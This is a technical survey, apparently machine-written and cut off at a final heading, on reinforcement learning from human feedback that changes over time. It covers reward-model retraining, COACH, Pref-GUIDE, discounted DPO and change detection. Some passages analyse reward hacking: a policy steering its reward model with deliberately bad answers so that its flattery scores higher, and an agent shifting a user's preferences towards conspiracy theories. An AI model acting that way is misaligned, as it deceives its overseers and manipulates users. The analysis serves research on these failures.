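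(∂²L/∂φ²)(dφ*/dθ) + ∂²L/∂φ∂θ = 0

and therefore

dφ*/dθ = −(∂²L/∂φ²)⁻¹ ∂²L/∂φ∂θ

A small example shows what goes wrong without the steering term. Suppose the policy chooses only the length of an answer, y, in hundreds of words. The true value is U = 4y − y², which is highest at 200 words. The reward model is too simple to represent a peak and scores an answer as wy, with a single adjustable weight w. After retraining on answers of the current length, w = U/y = 4 − y, so the score at that length is exactly right. The usual term is w, and the steering term is y × (−1), because each extra hundred words lowers the retrained weight by 1:

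| Length y | True value | Weight w after retraining | Usual term | Steering term | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | −1 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 | −3 | −2 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −4 | −4 |

A policy that follows the usual term keeps lengthening its answers until they reach 400 words and are worth nothing, while one that follows the sum stops at 200 words. The reward model scored answers of the current length correctly every time, but it was wrong about whether a longer answer would be better.

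Gauthier and colleagues call this kind of failure "alignment collapse". The policy exploits the reward model's blind spots, retraining on the resulting outputs doesn't remove those blind spots, and the policy never reaches the better solution the full gradient would lead to. They proved that ordinary training with linear reward models like this one can settle beyond the best point, under certain conditions on the learning rate and the true reward.

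### When the extra term corrects errors

The steering term can also be written as a bonus for each output. With a squared-error loss, the bonus is

−(r − U) · ḡᵀH⁻¹∇r

Here r − U is how much the reward model overrates the output, ∇r is the change in the model's parameters that would raise the output's score fastest, and ḡ is the average of ∇r over the policy's outputs. H is the curvature of the loss, ∂²L/∂φ².

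Gauthier and colleagues describe a policy that follows the full gradient as self-correcting, because it would avoid overrated outputs. But they also note that an output gets a bonus if training on it pushes the reward model towards overrating it, and that flattery can be the best strategy for a policy able to steer its reward model. Both are possible under the formula. If raising an overrated output's score would also raise the policy's scores in general, ḡᵀH⁻¹∇r is positive and the output gets a penalty. If raising its score would lower the others, the term is negative and the output gets a bonus.

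For example, suppose y now measures tone, from −1 for blunt to +1 for flattering, and the policy mostly flatters. The score is again wy, with w = 2. A bad blunt answer scores −2 but should score −3. Retraining on it raises w, which lowers its score but also raises the score of every flattering answer. A policy optimized to account for the effect of its answers on retraining would therefore produce a few bad blunt answers, because they would raise the scores of its flattering ones.

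So the full gradient increases the learned reward that the policy will get after retraining, which isn't always the true reward. The two were equal in the length example because the policy wrote answers of only one length and the retrained model scored that length correctly. Gauthier and colleagues do not prove in general that the full gradient leads to better behaviour. Their proof for linear models covers the failure of ordinary training, and their evidence that looking ahead helps comes from experiments with a simplified correction.

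They call the correction foresighted policy optimisation. It replaces ḡ with the output's own ∇r and leaves out H, so the bonus becomes

−(r − U) · ‖∇r‖²

The simplified version always penalises overrated outputs and favours underrated ones, because the squared length ‖∇r‖² can't be negative. This guarantee doesn't hold for the full gradient.

The simplified correction also needs U, the true reward, but if U were available for every output, the policy could train on it directly. Gauthier and colleagues therefore propose a "lookahead" version that estimates the overrating from the reward model's last update. If an answer's score fell after retraining, the reward model had probably been overrating it. This version doesn't need U to choose between answers, but the reward model still needs correct labels for training.

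### Tests of the correction

In one simulation, the policy chose 50 numbers, only three of which could add to the true reward, and the reward model was linear. Under ordinary training, the policy increasingly used the other 47 to raise the learned reward, and the true reward fell. With the correction, the policy ended close to the best possible choice. Because the policy made only one choice at a time, ḡ and ∇r were identical and the perverse bonus could not arise.

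Another simulation used ten numbers and a small neural network as the reward model, with two layers of 32 units. Over five repeated runs, ordinary training again missed the optimum, while corrected training came close to it. Gauthier and colleagues found that two other changes also helped ordinary training. With 256 units per layer, it largely avoided the collapse. With the small network, it came close to the optimum when the reward model kept training on all past data, but increasing the number of stored examples from one to 500 didn't reliably help.

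Both results fit the formula. If the reward model can match the true reward on everything the policy might produce, r − U is zero, so the steering term disappears. Old data help because they include outputs the policy has moved away from. In the length example, a model flexible enough to fit a curve could learn from earlier answers that 200 words is better than 300.

The mathematics also assumes that the reward model's loss curves upwards everywhere, but Gauthier and colleagues checked the small network at 81 points and found this was false at all of them. Even so, leaving out H changed the direction of the correction very little on average.

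For a more realistic test, they trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a language model with about one billion parameters. For each of 500 prompts, it wrote eight short answers and trained on the one with the best score. Another language model, Qwen3.5-9B, then compared the trained models' answers to the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions:

| Comparison | Wins | Losses | Ties | Win rate without ties |
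|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correction using the true reward, against ordinary training | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2% |
| Lookahead correction, against ordinary training | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6% |

The lookahead result is more relevant in practice, but the evidence for it is weak. A gap of that size would arise by chance about 3% of the time, and each method had only one training run.

The larger gain is hard to interpret because Gauthier and colleagues took the true reward from a frozen copy of the same Llama model instead of human judges, scoring each answer by the probability that copy assigned to its words. The correction therefore favoured answers that the original model would have been likely to write, and some of the gain may have come simply from changing the policy less. They don't report a comparison with the untrained model, which would help to settle this. The corrected model also declined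 to answer in four of the ten examples they print, including a question whose answer was the United Arab Emirates, and declining can improve results on a test that punishes confident falsehoods.

### What the loop needs from outside

A retraining loop needs some labels that don't depend on the reward model's own scores. In Shi and colleagues' fourth round, the reward model favoured the new policy while GPT-4's comparisons showed a decline, and no check based on the reward model's own scores could have revealed the disagreement. Their basic comparison between answers from the old and new policies is useful. If people had judged even a few hundred of those pairs in each round, their labels would have tested the assumption that the policy had improved.

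The labels also have to cover alternatives to the policy's current behavior. In the length example, correct scores for 300-word answers didn't stop the policy from writing longer ones. One correct comparison between a 300-word answer and a 200-word answer would have stopped it, because the reward model could fit that comparison only by making w negative.

Another language model can supply some of this outside judgement, as in Dynalize, but only for faults it can recognise. GLM 5.2 is given 32 answers at a time, and the algorithm keeps a penalty only if answers to at least two prompts provide evidence for it. This process could easily miss a rare but serious error in counselling. The policy also trains against the penalties, so it may move towards faults that both the reward model and the judge fail to detect.

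Keeping old labels is an easy way to preserve outside information, and it worked in Gauthier and colleagues' simulation because the true reward never changed. When evaluators change their minds, old labels bias the reward model towards judgements the evaluators would no longer make.

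## People whose standards change while they give feedback

In May 2000, researchers let users of LambdaMOO, an online community set in a text-based virtual mansion, train an agent called Cobot. Cobot spent most of its time in the Living Room, where five to twenty people were usually chatting. Every few minutes it chose one of nine actions, such as staying silent, raising a topic, introducing two users to each other or commenting on the mood of the room. Anyone present could type a command to reward or punish it. Hugs and spanks, which users already gave each other in text, counted as weaker feedback. *A Social Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Isbell, Shelton and colleagues, 2000) reports that Cobot took 63,123 actions in five months and received 3,171 rewards and punishments from 254 users, with about 95% of its actions drawing no response.

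### A separate value function for each user

Isbell and colleagues had Cobot learn a separate value function for each user instead of pooling the feedback. Each function estimated how much reward from that user each action would lead to, and Cobot acted on a mixture of the policies for whoever was in the room. This was partly to speed up learning. *Cobot in LambdaMOO* (Isbell, Kearns and colleagues, 2006) reports fewer than 700 training examples a month, and a single model would also have had to learn which of some 250 users made a difference. Separate value functions also kept the most active trainers from dominating Cobot's behavior. User M supplied 594 rewards and punishments, while 218 users gave 20 or fewer.

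For most users, Cobot's policy stayed close to random, because they gave too little feedback or showed no consistent preference. User M clearly liked roll calls, a word game in which someone announces a sentiment and everyone who shares it joins in. Cobot's policy chose a roll call 99% of the time for User M, compared with 22% at random. User S preferred comments on the mood of the room, and the policy chose them 38% of the time for that user, compared with 11% at random. When either user was present, Cobot's behaviour shifted towards that user's favourites.

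Yet Cobot's average reward per action fell over the five months. Isbell and colleagues give two reasons. Users got bored, so an action that amused them at first could later annoy them. Satisfied users also stopped giving feedback because they saw no need to keep praising Cobot.

The second effect alone can make a successful agent look like a failing one. Suppose half of Cobot's actions suit a user, who rewards 30% of the good ones with +1 and punishes 10% of the bad ones with −1. The average reward is 0.15 − 0.05 = 0.10. Later, 90% of the actions suit the user, who now responds to only 5% of either kind. The average falls to 0.045 − 0.005 = 0.04, even though Cobot's behaviour has improved.

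There is better evidence that trainers fall silent than that they get bored. Users M and S both gave less feedback over time, even though Cobot had learned what they liked. Fatigue could also explain this decline, and the logs don't show which explanation is right. For boredom, Isbell and colleagues rely mainly on their own experience of LambdaMOO, where users valued novelty, and they describe the effect as difficult to quantify.

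One user's data suggest that an agent can learn to anticipate boredom. User O seemed to dislike roll calls mostly when there had been many of them or when Cobot was repeating the same one. Cobot could learn this because its designers had included recent roll calls in the state. This made User O's reward roughly stationary, since the same action in the same state earned much the same response. The design applies the hidden-variable description of a changing reward, and it works only if the designers guess which variable matters.

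### Feedback that depends on the agent's usual behaviour

People may also judge the same action differently because the agent has improved. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) tested this with a virtual dog. Online participants had to train it to walk to a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing green ones. After every step, they gave feedback on a slider from −50 (a mild electric shock) to +50 (praise and treats).

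The dog's behaviour was scripted. In the first two attempts it was bad (it walked straight through the green squares), alright (it avoided them but took a detour) or good (it took the shortest permitted route). In the third attempt, every dog took the detour. MacGlashan and colleagues compared the feedback on the first step of that attempt:

| Behaviour in the first two attempts | Mean feedback | Median feedback |
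|---|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 | +24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

People tended to reward the step if the dog had behaved badly before and to punish it otherwise. MacGlashan and colleagues conclude that human feedback resembles an advantage, which is the value of an action minus the value of the agent's usual behaviour in the same state.

Suppose an action is worth 6, and a person scores it relative to the agent's usual behaviour. If that behaviour is worth 4, the action scores +2. Once the agent improves to 6, the same action scores 0, and at 8 it scores −2, though the task hasn't changed. A reward model fitted to all three scores would predict their average, 0, which is right only for the middle stage.

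The table supports the general idea better than the exact definition. A dog that takes the detour for the third time is doing no better or worse than usual, so its advantage is zero. But participants punished it at least as much as the dog that had got worse. Perhaps they were comparing it with the behaviour they had asked for, or losing patience because it wasn't improving.

### Learning from advantages with COACH

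The algorithm that MacGlashan and colleagues built on this idea is called COACH, short for Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans. It has no reward model. After feedback f on action a in state s, it changes the policy's parameters θ directly:

θ ← θ + αf∇log π(a|s)

where α is the learning rate. Positive feedback makes the action more likely, negative feedback makes it less likely, and silence changes nothing. A satisfied user like User M can therefore stop responding without undoing what the agent has learned.

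COACH can also tolerate a trainer who becomes stricter. Suppose the agent chooses equally often between an action worth 6 and one worth 4. A lenient trainer with a standard of 4 gives them +2 and 0, while a strict one with a standard of 8 gives them −2 and −4. If a single number controls the choice, namely the log-odds of the better action, then ∇log π is +0.5 for the better action and −0.5 for the worse one. The average push towards the better action is

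- (2 × 0.5 + 0 × (−0.5)) / 2 = 0.5 with the lenient trainer
- (−2 × 0.5 + (−4) × (−0.5)) / 2 = 0.5 with the strict trainer

The standard cancels out because the probabilities of all the actions in a state add up to 1, so raising some lowers others. This holds for any standard that applies equally to every action in a state, as long as the agent samples its actions from its policy.

MacGlashan and colleagues used COACH to teach a wheeled robot five behaviours, each in less than two minutes. These included following a ball and going back and forth between a ball and a cylinder. They also tried TAMER, an earlier method that fits a reward model to the feedback and picks the action with the highest predicted reward. TAMER learned the three simpler behaviours but failed on the two that combined several skills.

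A small experiment shows what went wrong. The trainer first taught the TAMER robot to stay still near the ball by giving many rapid rewards, which added up to a large score, and then taught it to drive forward when it saw only the cylinder. When both objects were present, the robot correctly stayed still and the trainer rewarded it once, but it then drove forward. The single reward was smaller than the score TAMER had predicted for staying still, so it lowered that prediction below the one for driving forward. In COACH, by contrast, any praise makes the action it follows more likely.

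The trainer was one of the paper's co-authors, who knew which training strategies COACH was built to exploit, so the robot results are weak evidence of how well it works with ordinary users. COACH allows for a trainer whose praise changes because the agent improves. It should also be able to follow a trainer who starts to want something else, because new feedback keeps changing the policy, but MacGlashan and colleagues kept the desired behaviour the same during each session, so they didn't test this.

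That flexibility is harder to keep when the algorithm reuses old feedback. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (Arumugam, Lee and colleagues, 2019) extended COACH to neural networks and trained agents in Minecraft with 10 to 15 minutes of feedback. To learn more from each response, the algorithm stores the actions that led up to it and trains on them repeatedly. Because the policy has changed since then, it multiplies each stored action's contribution by the ratio of the action's current probability to its old one. But the ratio doesn't update the feedback. If the trainer praised an action worth 6 when the agent's actions were usually worth 4, that praise is still stored after they are usually worth 8. If the probability of the praised action has risen from 0.2 to 0.6, the ratio triples the weight of the outdated praise.

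### A flaw in COACH and an episodic fix

In *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) argue that COACH can settle on a poor policy when a trainer's feedback doesn't represent advantages, because the algorithm ignores the discount factor γ. A trainer might instead reward each step for its immediate worth, or just mark each action as right or wrong.

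In their example, going left earns 4 and then 10, while going right earns 10 at once. With discount factor γ, left is worth 4 + 10γ, so it is the better choice only if γ is above 0.6. When γ = 0.5, left is worth 9 and right is worth 10, but COACH adds up the rewards without discounting, gets 14 for left, and chooses the wrong direction.

Their variant, episodic COACH or E-COACH, multiplies the update at step t of each episode by γᵗ:

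e ← e + ∇log π(aₜ|sₜ)

θ ← θ + αγᵗfe

The trace e adds up the gradients of all the actions so far, so feedback also affects earlier decisions. In the example, E-COACH counts the later reward of 10 as 5 and goes right. Shah and colleagues proved that E-COACH converges with all three kinds of feedback, although it may reach only a local optimum with immediate rewards and advantages.

Shah and colleagues write in their summary that COACH can behave suboptimally with all three kinds of feedback, but in their analysis they accept that it should converge when the feedback is an advantage. The fix therefore matters most for trainers who don't behave as MacGlashan and colleagues expect. In a grid-world test, E-COACH learned well from each kind of feedback, but it was compared only with Q-learning and TAMER, so the test doesn't show how much it improves on COACH.

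The proof for right-or-wrong feedback also assumes that the agent can keep collecting marks forever. On a board where the attempt ends at the goal, the agent can earn more by delaying. Suppose it is one move from the goal, each correct move earns 1, each wrong move earns 0, and γ = 0.9. Entering the goal immediately earns 1. Stepping away, stepping back and then entering earns 0 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 1.71. Positive rewards from a discriminator create the same incentive to prolong an episode.

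All of these proofs require the trainer to follow one rule consistently. Advantage feedback can change as the agent improves, but what the trainer ultimately wants must stay the same.

### Comparing judgements made seconds apart

COACH needs a trainer who keeps watching. To let the agent go on learning after the person leaves, Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *GUIDE*, train a model to reproduce that person's feedback. They recruited 50 adults with no knowledge of the algorithm and asked them to guide agents in three games:

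- Bowling, where the agent chooses where to start the ball and how to steer it
- Find Treasure, a search through a maze that the agent can see only partly
- Hide and Seek, a chase through a similar maze after an opponent that runs away

Participants gave continuous feedback by moving the mouse over a scale, and the agent's reward was this feedback plus the game's own reward. In each session, a person guided the agent for up to ten minutes, then a model fitted to that person's scores took over. In the two maze games, agents guided by the 15 people who did best on a set of cognitive tests had success rates up to 30% higher than agents trained without human feedback.

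The model treats a person's feedback as a fixed function of the state and the action. If the same behaviour earns 0.8 at the start of a session and −0.2 near the end, the best single prediction is 0.3, which matches neither judgement. *Pref-GUIDE* (Ji and Chen, 2025) therefore turns the recorded scores into comparisons between moments close together in time, when the person's standard should be roughly constant.

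Each score belongs to a clip of three consecutive images and the agent's actions. A window contains ten scores in a row, which cover five seconds and form 45 pairs. In each pair, the clip with the higher score counts as preferred. If the scores differ by less than 5% of the feedback range, or 0.1 on a scale from −1 to 1, the pair counts as a tie. A reward model r then learns from the comparisons with the Bradley–Terry formula, which gives the probability that clip A beats clip B:

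P(A beats B) = exp r(A) / (exp r(A) + exp r(B))

The window moves forward one score at a time, so consecutive windows share most of their pairs. Ten minutes of feedback contain about 1,200 scores, which form 1,191 windows with a total of 53,595 pairs. Only 10,755 of those pairs are distinct, and they all come from the same 1,200 judgements.

Ji and Chen call this version Pref-GUIDE Individual because each reward model learns from one person. In a second version, Pref-GUIDE Voting, all 50 models vote on every pair of clips. If 30 vote for clip A, 10 vote for clip B and 10 vote for a tie, the label is (30 + 5)/50 = 0.7. A final reward model trains on these averages, which preserve how much the models agreed.

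### Results of Pref-GUIDE

Ji and Chen started from GUIDE's saved agents and trained them with the new reward models for another 15 minutes in Bowling and 50 minutes in each maze game. They averaged each result over five runs.

With feedback from the 15 people who did best on the cognitive tests, Pref-GUIDE Individual beat GUIDE in all three games. With feedback from all 50 people, it did slightly worse than GUIDE in Find Treasure. Pref-GUIDE Voting did best in every game with both groups. In the maze games, it beat a reward that experts designed from the agent's distance to the target and the area it had explored.

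Voting uses much more human feedback than the methods it beat. GUIDE and Pref-GUIDE Individual each learn from one person's ten-minute session, while voting uses 50 such sessions, more than eight hours in total. Ji and Chen also trained a single reward model on everyone's data. It did worse than voting in the maze games but better in Bowling, so the extra data can't explain all of voting's advantage, and voting isn't always the best way to use that data. A simple majority vote, which ignores how close the result was, did worse than the averaged vote in all three games.

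They suggest that voting filters out noise from less consistent evaluators, but their count of winning votes makes this less convincing. The 15 people with the lowest test scores, who made up 30% of the voters, supplied between 29.0% and 30.0% of the winning votes, while the top 15 supplied between 29.9% and 31.0%. If the low scorers' models had been much noisier, they should have been outvoted more often. Voting may still average out errors, but the errors seem to be spread across the whole group.

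Averaging also makes sense only because everyone wanted the agent to win the same games. Among Cobot's users, User M liked roll calls and User S liked comments on the mood, and taking a vote between them would have meant treating this difference in taste as noise.

### Which changes a short window can cancel

Suppose someone scores clip A at 0.6 and clip B at 0.2, then becomes stricter and subtracts 0.5 from every score. The scores become 0.1 and −0.3, but A is still 0.4 higher, so the comparison is the same. A gradual change is negligible within a window. If the standard rises by 0.5 over ten minutes, it changes by less than 0.004 between the first and last scores in a window, far below the 0.1 needed to break a tie.

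However, a slow improvement in the agent is just as hard to detect. If its behaviour improves by 0.5 over ten minutes, no single window contains much of that improvement. The reward model has to learn what is good from differences between one moment and the next.

Other changes don't cancel out. If the person starts using a narrower part of the scale, a difference of 0.4 might shrink to 0.08 and become a tie. If the person switches from preferring A to preferring B, and 70% of the comparisons come from before the switch, the best fit to the data is P(A beats B) = 0.7, which gives A a reward 0.85 higher than B's. The agent then keeps training towards the abandoned preference, unless the method gives newer comparisons more weight. Voting doesn't help if most people change their minds in the same way.

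Ji and Chen's motivating example is an evaluator who at first rewards an agent for exploring but later penalises exploration because the agent should be heading for the goal. This could be either kind of change. If the evaluator always ranked heading for the goal above exploring, and exploring above standing still, only the standard has risen, and the windows preserve the ranking. But if exploring was better at first because nobody knew where the treasure was, and later became a waste of time, the ranking itself has changed. A model given three images and no history may not be able to distinguish these cases.

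To show that standards shift, Ji and Chen plotted the clips with similar-looking ones close together and coloured each by its score. Similar clips often had very different scores. For one participant, they also compared selected clips with close matches at least 100 time steps away and again found large differences in score. The plots show that the feedback was inconsistent, but the cause could be random noise, inattention or something outside the clip.

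Delay could also explain this. Zhang and colleagues shift everyone's feedback by two seconds in Bowling and one second in the maze games, based on preliminary trials on themselves. With two scores per second, if someone reacts half a second later than this, each of their scores goes to the clip after the one they meant. This could easily change which of two neighbouring clips scores higher.

If standards drift, scores for similar clips should differ more the further apart the clips are in the session, whereas with random noise, the time between clips shouldn't matter. The plots don't show whether score differences depend on the time between clips.

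Ji and Chen also removed one component at a time, and this ablation is better evidence of drift. Performance dropped when they compared clips from the whole session instead of from short windows, and noise alone wouldn't easily explain that drop. But attempts in the maze games last at most 15 seconds, so clips from the same window usually come from the same attempt. The windows may help partly because the clips being compared show behaviour in the same maze. Performance also dropped when Ji and Chen removed the tie rule, which suggests that many small differences in the scores were noise.

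### Agents that can change the evaluator

Some of the boredom in LambdaMOO may have been Cobot's own doing, since users can't tire of a joke they haven't heard. Carroll and colleagues describe such cases with a decision process that includes the evaluator's state of mind, θ. This covers beliefs and moods as well as preferences. An action can change θ along with the rest of the world, and each θ has a reward function R_θ. The sum of rewards as the person experiences them is

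R_θ₀(s₀, a₀, s₁) + R_θ₁(s₁, a₁, s₂) + …

An agent that maximises this sum can raise it by acting better by the person's current standards or by changing those standards. For Bob, the user who comes to like conspiracy theories, the first one the agent shows him earns −100, because he still dislikes them, and each later one earns 100. The total is 0 after two steps, 100 after three and 800 after ten, so if doing nothing earns zero, showing him conspiracy theories is better over three or more steps. Carroll and colleagues proved a more general result for a person who has two possible reward functions and cannot return to the first after switching to the second. If the long-run average reward is higher after the switch than it could be without it, every policy that is optimal over a long enough horizon will cause the switch.

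Planning only one step ahead would protect Bob, but it can cause other harm. Clickbait gets a high immediate rating but loses the user's trust later, so only an agent that plans further ahead has a reason to avoid it. Similarly, an agent that accounted for User O's future boredom would use Cobot's roll calls less often.

Freezing the person's original standard doesn't remove the problem either. Carroll and colleagues borrow an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit about a man who wants above all to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. An agent loyal to his first ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there, although by his new standards every day of it is worth −10. They compare eight possible objectives and find a fault in each:

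| Standard used to judge the agent | Main problem |
|---|---|
| The person's standard at each moment | Can reward converting Bob |
| The standard at the end | Rewards converting Bob even in a single step |
| The standard at the start | Ignores legitimate changes of mind |
| The standards the person would have had without the agent | Gives no credit for helping the person develop further |
| The standard at each moment, with no influence on it allowed | May leave little the agent can do |
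| The current standard, one step ahead | Allows clickbait and limits the agent's abilities |
| One standard chosen as correct | Someone has to choose it |
| All possible standards, none of which may be worse off than if the agent did nothing | May permit only doing nothing |

The last objective, one of Carroll and colleagues' own proposals, allows influence that every version of the person would accept, such as good teaching, but in Bob's case it permits only inaction. Carroll and colleagues reach these conclusions with small invented examples in which the agent knows every possible reward function and how each action changes it, both of which a real system would have to estimate.

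Retraining the reward model doesn't solve this, because Bob will sincerely rate conspiracy theories highly after his conversion. His ratings alone also can't show whether the agent caused that conversion. Carroll and colleagues define influence by comparing how his standards develop with how they would have developed if the agent had done nothing, which his ratings don't record. A recommender service could estimate its influence on users in general by withholding some recommendations from a randomly chosen group and comparing how that group's preferences develop with those of other users.

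## Discounting old feedback and detecting that the reward has changed

An agent can respond to a changing reward, whatever the cause, by giving feedback less weight as it ages, discarding old feedback after detecting a change, or trying to learn how the reward changes over time. Comparing these responses requires a measure of how much reward an agent loses when the best behaviour keeps changing.

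### Regret when the best policy changes

Regret is the reward an agent misses compared with some ideal. The ordinary version compares the agent with the best single policy for the whole run, which can be too lenient. Suppose the goal on the board swaps corners every 300 episodes for 1,500 episodes, so that it spends 900 of them in the top left. An agent that always walks to the top left has no regret by this standard, although it fails 600 times. Dynamic regret instead compares the agent with the best policy for each episode:

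Regret(T) = Σₜ (V*ₜ − Vₜ)

Here V*ₜ is the best possible average return in episode t, and Vₜ is the average return of the agent's policy. The same agent has a dynamic regret of 600 × 0.48, or about 287.

If the reward could change arbitrarily in every episode, no algorithm could guarantee low dynamic regret, so the guarantees all assume some limit on change. One common limit is a variation budget, which caps the total amount of change:

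Σₜ maxₐ |μₜ₊₁(a) − μₜ(a)| ≤ V_T

where μₜ(a) is the average reward for action a at time t. Another is the number of change points, N_T, which ignores their size. A reward that drops from 1 to 0 in one jump has a total variation of 1 and one change point. If it falls in 100 equal steps, the total variation is still 1, but there are 100 change points.

Changing rewards make rare feedback more expensive. Li and Li (2025), in *Constrained Feedback Learning for Non-Stationary Multi-Armed Bandits*, studied agents that choose repeatedly among K actions, as if among slot machines, but may look at the reward only B times in T rounds. They proved that, in the worst case, any algorithm's dynamic regret is at least of order

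K^(1/3) V_T^(1/3) T / B^(1/3)

Halving this floor takes eight times as many labels. When the reward is fixed, four times as many are enough, because the corresponding floor scales as 1/√B.

Li and Li also give an algorithm that nearly matches the lower bound. It runs copies of a standard learner on several time scales, an idea they took from an earlier method called MASTER. *DARLING* (Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli, 2026) reports an error in the step of MASTER's proof that calculates how often such copies start. The lower bound doesn't depend on that step.

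### Giving old feedback less weight

Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, discount old comparisons when they train a language model. They start from direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the model on people's choices between pairs of responses without fitting a separate reward model. Their version, non-stationary DPO, multiplies the loss for each comparison by a weight that shrinks with age:

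L(θ) = −Σᵢ γ^(T − tᵢ − 1) log σ(hᵢ)

hᵢ = τ log [π_θ(aᵢ|xᵢ) / π_ref(aᵢ|xᵢ)] − τ log [π_θ(aᵢ′|xᵢ) / π_ref(aᵢ′|xᵢ)]

At time tᵢ, someone preferred response aᵢ to aᵢ′ for the prompt xᵢ. T is the present time, π_ref is the starting model, τ sets the scale, and σ(h) = 1/(1 + e⁻ʰ). The difference hᵢ measures how far training has shifted the model towards the preferred response. In this formula, γ discounts past feedback rather than future rewards, as it would in a return. Setting γ to 1 gives ordinary DPO.

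Suppose a dataset has the same number of comparisons from each of 100 time steps, and every preference reverses at step 81. The old preferences outnumber the new ones by 80 to 20, so ordinary DPO learns the old ones. Discounting with γ = 0.95 gives the last 20 steps 65% of the total weight, so the model learns the new preferences.

For policies that score responses by a weighted sum of d features, Son and colleagues proved that the gap in average reward between the trained policy and the best policy for time T is at most of order

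d √B_T / n^(1/4)

where n is the number of comparisons and B_T is the total distance that the best policy's weights have moved. They call this gap regret too, but it covers only the present and doesn't add up past losses. Halving the bound takes 16 times as many comparisons, against four times for standard methods with a fixed reward. The proof needs some comparisons from every time step, which rare feedback may not supply. It also sets γ to 1 − √(B_T/(dT)), so someone has to know in advance how much preferences will drift.

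### Tests with simulated drift

In a small simulation, Son and colleagues drew 20 comparisons at each of 100 time steps. Preferences stayed fixed for 33 steps, changed gradually over the next 33, then stayed fixed again. They compared non-stationary DPO with ordinary DPO and with a sliding window, which uses only the most recent comparisons. Non-stationary DPO and the sliding window reached similar accuracy, and both clearly beat ordinary DPO. Non-stationary DPO needed fewer training steps than the sliding window, even when the window was 33 steps long and so contained only comparisons from after the drift. Its accuracy was also similar for any γ from 0.5 to 0.9. The formula in the proof gives a γ of about 0.94 for this amount of drift.

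They then trained Llama-2-7b-chat, a language model with seven billion parameters, on three kinds of simulated drift:

- Answers to questions about world affairs shifted gradually from typical American opinions to German, Japanese or Brazilian ones. Non-stationary DPO predicted the final preferences with more than 60% accuracy, compared with about 55% for methods that ignored time.
- One reward model labelled the comparisons before a change point and another labelled them afterwards. Ordinary DPO did worst when the change came late and affected most of the labels.
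- A score for helpfulness gave way to a score for safety, suddenly or gradually. With gradual change, non-stationary DPO was more than ten percentage points more accurate than ordinary DPO.

The gap reached 20 points in the tests with sudden changes, but disappeared when the change affected 70% of the labels or fewer. Adding the date to each prompt so the model could infer the trend itself did not help much.

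In the helpfulness tests, Son and colleagues gave the new method one advantage by setting γ according to the change point t_c, which a real developer would rarely know. They used γ = 1 − log(100)/(100 − t_c), so a change at step 80 gives γ = 0.77. For the other two kinds of drift, they used a fixed γ of 0.95, which makes those results more convincing. No test used people whose preferences had really changed.

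### How much feedback survives the discount

The weights γᵏ add up to 1/(1 − γ), so γ = 0.95 keeps the equivalent of about 20 time steps of feedback and γ = 0.99 keeps about 100. With 100 comparisons per step, as in the tests with two reward models, 20 steps contain 2,000 comparisons. But if an evaluator judges one attempt in ten and each attempt counts as a time step, 20 steps contain two judgements and 100 steps contain ten. An agent that succeeds once in 20 attempts would then usually have no recent judged success to learn from.

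A longer memory keeps more feedback but adapts more slowly. Keeping 59 judgements at this rate takes a memory of 590 attempts, or γ = 0.998. On the board where the goal swaps corners, feedback from before a move would still have 60% of the weight when the goal moved back 300 episodes later. Discounting by the number of labels instead of by time would keep a constant amount of feedback, but some of it could be very old.

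Forgetting also limits accuracy while nothing is changing. With γ = 0.95 and one judgement per step, an estimate of a 50% success rate has a standard error of eight percentage points, no matter how long the reward stays the same. (Pref-GUIDE's short windows avoid this loss because the reward model still learns from the whole session.)

### How long a change takes to detect

An agent that waits for evidence of a change can use all its feedback until then. CUSUM, a standard detection rule, keeps a running score. After each episode, it adds the logarithm of the ratio of the outcome's likelihood under the new reward to its likelihood under the old one. The rule sets the score to zero if it would become negative, and signals a change when the score reaches a threshold.

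A higher threshold causes fewer false alarms but a longer wait. If A is the average number of episodes between false alarms, the shortest possible average delay is roughly

delay ≈ ln A / KL(new, old)

For a success rate that changes from p to q,

KL(new, old) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

This is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how easy two distributions are to tell apart. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) explains the formula by treating KL as the average evidence from each episode after the change and ln A as the total evidence the detector needs. *Asymptotically Optimal Change Detection for Unnormalized Pre- and Post-Change Distributions* (2024) gives the same formula for the delay of CUSUM.

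With one false alarm per 10,000 episodes, ln A is 9.21:

| Change in success rate | A failure adds | A success adds | Average evidence per episode | Delay in episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% to 50% | 1.61 | −0.59 | 0.511 | about 18 |
| 5% to 1% | 0.04 | −1.61 | 0.0247 | about 370 |

The second change takes far longer to detect, although it removes four-fifths of the agent's successes. If an evaluator judges one attempt in ten, the delays in the table are measured in judgements, so the second delay is about 3,700 attempts.

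The formula is exact only in the limit of very rare false alarms, and it can overstate the delay when each episode supplies little evidence. If the success rate falls from 5% to zero, the formula gives a delay of 180 episodes, but a rule that raises an alarm after 122 failures in a row has fewer than one false alarm per 10,000 episodes. The true delay for the fall from 5% to 1% is therefore probably well below 370 episodes, though still many times longer than the delay for the fall from 90% to 50%.

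CUSUM also requires both success rates, and an agent usually has to estimate the old one from its records. If the agent misses a change, those records mix data from before and after it. Suppose an agent earns an average of 8 for 50 episodes, then 4 for another 50, and misses the drop. Its overall average is now 6, so a later change to 6 looks like no change. Gafni, Iyengar and Zeevi (2026), in *The Cost of Learning Under Multiple Change Points*, call this endogenous confounding, because the learner's failure to discard old data makes the next change harder to detect.

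Gafni and colleagues' algorithm compares the average observation before and after every possible split since its last restart, and raises an alarm only if the difference is large relative to the noise. It can miss small or brief changes, but they proved that ignoring these adds little error. The algorithm's total error in tracking a changing average is close to the best that any algorithm can guarantee, and this result doesn't assume a minimum size or spacing for the changes. However, their learner receives an observation at every step regardless of what it does, while a reinforcement learning agent receives rewards only for the actions it chooses.

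### What to do after an alarm

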